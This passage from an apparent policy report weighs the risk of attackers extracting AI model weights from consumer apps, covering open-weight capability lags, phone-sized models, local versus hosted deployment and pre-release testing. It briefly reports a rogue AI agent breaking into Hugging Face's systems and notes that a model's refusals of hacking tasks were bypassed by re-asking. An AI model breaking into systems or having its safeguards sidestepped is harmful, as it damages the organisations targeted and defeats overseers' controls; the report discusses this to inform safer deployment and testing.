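The marginal-risk argument holds that an extraction does little harm if people can already download an equally capable model. The relevant quantity is the difference between the risk after the extraction and the risk there would have been anyway:

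marginal risk = risk with the extracted model − risk without it

This is a sensible way to compare risks, and it can be tested roughly by measuring how far open-weight models trail closed ones. If the lag is L months and an attacker extracts a model when it is a months old, the copy gives people a capability they would otherwise lack for about

max(0, L − a) months

If a comparable model becomes available elsewhere six months after a model's release, an attacker who extracts the model on release day gains a six-month head start. If extraction takes eight months, the attacker gains no head start.

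How far open-weight models lag behind closed ones depends on what researchers test. In May 2026, Epoch AI reported an average lag of four months since January on its general capability index. In mid-2026, AISI tested hacking skill and found a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for models released in the first nine months of 2025. The best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, did about as well on 70 short tasks as closed models released four months earlier. In a simulated attack on a company network, which AISI estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. Epoch AI later found a lag of 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 on its hacking index.

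These numbers support the marginal-risk argument only for models that are at least several months old, and we can learn little from them about sudden advances. AISI saw some of the largest jumps it had ever measured in two closed models released in April 2026, and warned that its estimate didn't predict whether open-weight models would match them. CAISI, a US government centre, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the strongest open-weight model for hacking when it was released, but that it was significantly weaker than the best closed American models.

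An average can also hide a gap in the one ability that matters. A model for designing proteins might have no open-weight equal even if general chatbots do, and AISI cautions against applying its results to other fields. The argument also doesn't cover harms that depend on a particular model. A criminal who wants to fool a bank's face check needs to study that bank's model, so a better one from the internet wouldn't replace it.

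The argument also depends on other developers' releases staying fixed. If several developers each decide that a leak hardly matters because the others' models will soon be public, they could all take less care to prevent leaks and so shorten the lag their reasoning relies on.

### What fits on a phone or PC

A developer judging the risk of extraction has to compare the app's model with open-weight models that run on the same hardware. GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, needs at least 217 GB of memory, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.3* (2026), which is far more than an ordinary PC has. If someone extracted an equally capable 4 GB model from a protected app, it would add a great deal of risk because almost anyone could run the copy.

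Those models are improving quickly. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models of a year earlier or less. PrismML's Bonsai 27B shows what now fits on a phone. It is a compressed version of an open-weight model from Alibaba with 27 billion weights, which normally takes up

27 × 10⁹ weights × 2 bytes = 54 GB

The smallest version stores each weight as one of two values and takes up about 3.9 GB. On an iPhone 17 Pro Max, it produces about 11 tokens per second. A full charge would last about 67,000 tokens, or 1.7 hours of continuous use.

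PrismML reports that the compressed model averages 76.1 on 15 tests, about 90% of the original's 85.0. A 5.9 GB version for laptops scores 80.5. These are the company's own scores. It also reports that performance hardly dropped in mathematics and programming, but dropped more in understanding images, following instructions and using software tools. A cyberattacker would probably want a model that is good with tools, so the average may overstate how useful Bonsai would be for an attack.

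Few phones can run a powerful model comfortably. The Decoder reports that an iPhone with 12 GB of memory gives a single app only about 6 GB. In Separate Concerns' *Mobile AI is different* (2026), an engineer who works on phone models says an app can rely on only about 2 GB on a phone with 8 GB.

Apple has found another way around the memory limit. The consultancy Thoughtworks reports in *Model sovereignty is not about owning the model* that an Apple phone model keeps its 20 billion weights in the phone's storage and uses only 1 to 4 billion per request. If a developer encrypted the stored weights, this design might also slow an attacker, who would have to collect the model from memory over many requests.

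The marginal-risk argument is fairly strong for most models that fit on a phone today, since an attacker can download Bonsai for free. It could weaken if a developer learns to compress its best closed model as much as PrismML compressed Alibaba's model, because the developer could then put a model on phones that is more capable than any open-weight model of that size.

### The case for running models locally

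Companies have good reasons not to send their data to an AI developer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has been able to store data from customers' use of its Fable model, which it says it does only to check for misuse. A large American utility cancelled a trial of Fable because Anthropic would not permanently commit to storing none of its data, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*. The aerospace company Northrop Grumman runs open-weight models on servers with no outside connection. PYMNTS's *Small AI Models Give Banks a Way to Keep Sensitive Data In-House* makes the case for banks keeping their data in-house too, which they can now do with models small enough to run on a laptop or a single chip.

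The dispute over Fable shows that monitoring has a drawback for customers. The records that let a developer catch a criminal also contain other people's trade secrets.

A local model works without a connection, and each additional answer costs only electricity. The owner of an open-weight model also doesn't depend on its provider's plans. Providers can shut down hosted models, and Thoughtworks notes that one will shut down two families of them in January 2027. But the owner takes on other work, such as sending new versions to every device and testing models that run offline.

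Outsiders can examine open weights more closely than a hosted model, and AISI does safety research that requires the weights. Defenders can use open-weight models too. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when a rogue OpenAI agent broke into its systems. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that a system that stops one attack can help stop millions more. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, Papadatos of SaferAI calls this overstated, because a criminal gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't.

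A copy-protected app provides only some of these benefits. The data can stay on the device, and the model can work offline if the licence allows it. But the customer depends on a company that can stop renewing licences, and outside researchers can't examine encrypted weights without breaking the protection. Independence and outside scrutiny are arguments for open weights, so a developer shouldn't use them to justify a locked model.

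### The case for hosting

*Securing the AI Lifecycle*, by the research organisation RAND, advises: "Store weights on secure servers, not local devices". It also recommends encrypting the weights in storage and in transit, and limiting access to authorised staff. The advice addresses theft and tampering, but not whether privacy or offline use might be worth the risk. A developer who puts the weights in a consumer app can't follow this advice, so for a model that would be dangerous in the wrong hands, it amounts to advice against shipping the model in an app.

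Hosting also lets a developer correct mistakes. AISI points out that a developer who publishes weights permanently gives up the chance to improve the safeguards. DeepSeek's open-weight V4-Pro occasionally refused AISI's hacking tasks, but asking again a few times got around the refusals.

The main objection to hosting is that it concentrates power in a few companies, which decide who may use the technology and also profit from selling it. Shevlane replies that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Someone would still have to write and enforce those rules. He also argues that publishing a model gives people the freedom to use it as they like but no say over how others use it. He compares this to handcuffs, since making them widely available doesn't give everyone the power to make arrests. The comparison is fair for surveillance systems, which mostly benefit people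 who already have authority, but less convincing for a general assistant, which can be quite useful to someone with no power.

### What to assume and test before shipping

A developer who puts a model in a consumer app should assume that someone will extract the weights, remove the filters and refusals, and share the result. The most important test is therefore to take the unprotected weights, train away the refusals, give the model suitable tools and measure what it can do. This test needs real effort, because a half-hearted attempt will make the model look safer than it is. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance.

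The developer should then run the same tests on the strongest open-weight model that works on the same hardware. If the app's model has a dangerous ability that the open-weight model lacks, the developer should host its model on a server or ship a weaker one. Good encryption justifies shipping the more dangerous model only if defenders have a plan they can finish before the encryption is likely to fail.

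Testing the protection itself is still worthwhile, because it shows roughly how long the protection would delay an attacker. Outside testers should have the same kinds of devices as ordinary customers, valid licences, AI agents to help with reverse engineering, and months to work. They should record when they can first use the model freely through the app and, separately, when they first have a working copy outside it, since an attacker may only need to use the model through the app.

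If the testers all fail, that proves less than it seems to. Suppose that 20 of them work independently and none succeeds. The highest success rate per tester that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% confidence level, is the p for which

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 14%

A popular app could attract more than 20 capable attackers, and they can share what they learn.

Developers should also practise withdrawing the model. They can cancel the licence on a test device, disconnect the device from the internet, and see how long the model keeps working. With an appliance, they need to know who can open the case and what happens when the machine loses contact with the operator. Making the model stop after a few days without contact would limit what a thief could do with a stolen machine, but a customer such as a hospital may not accept a model that depends on a connection.
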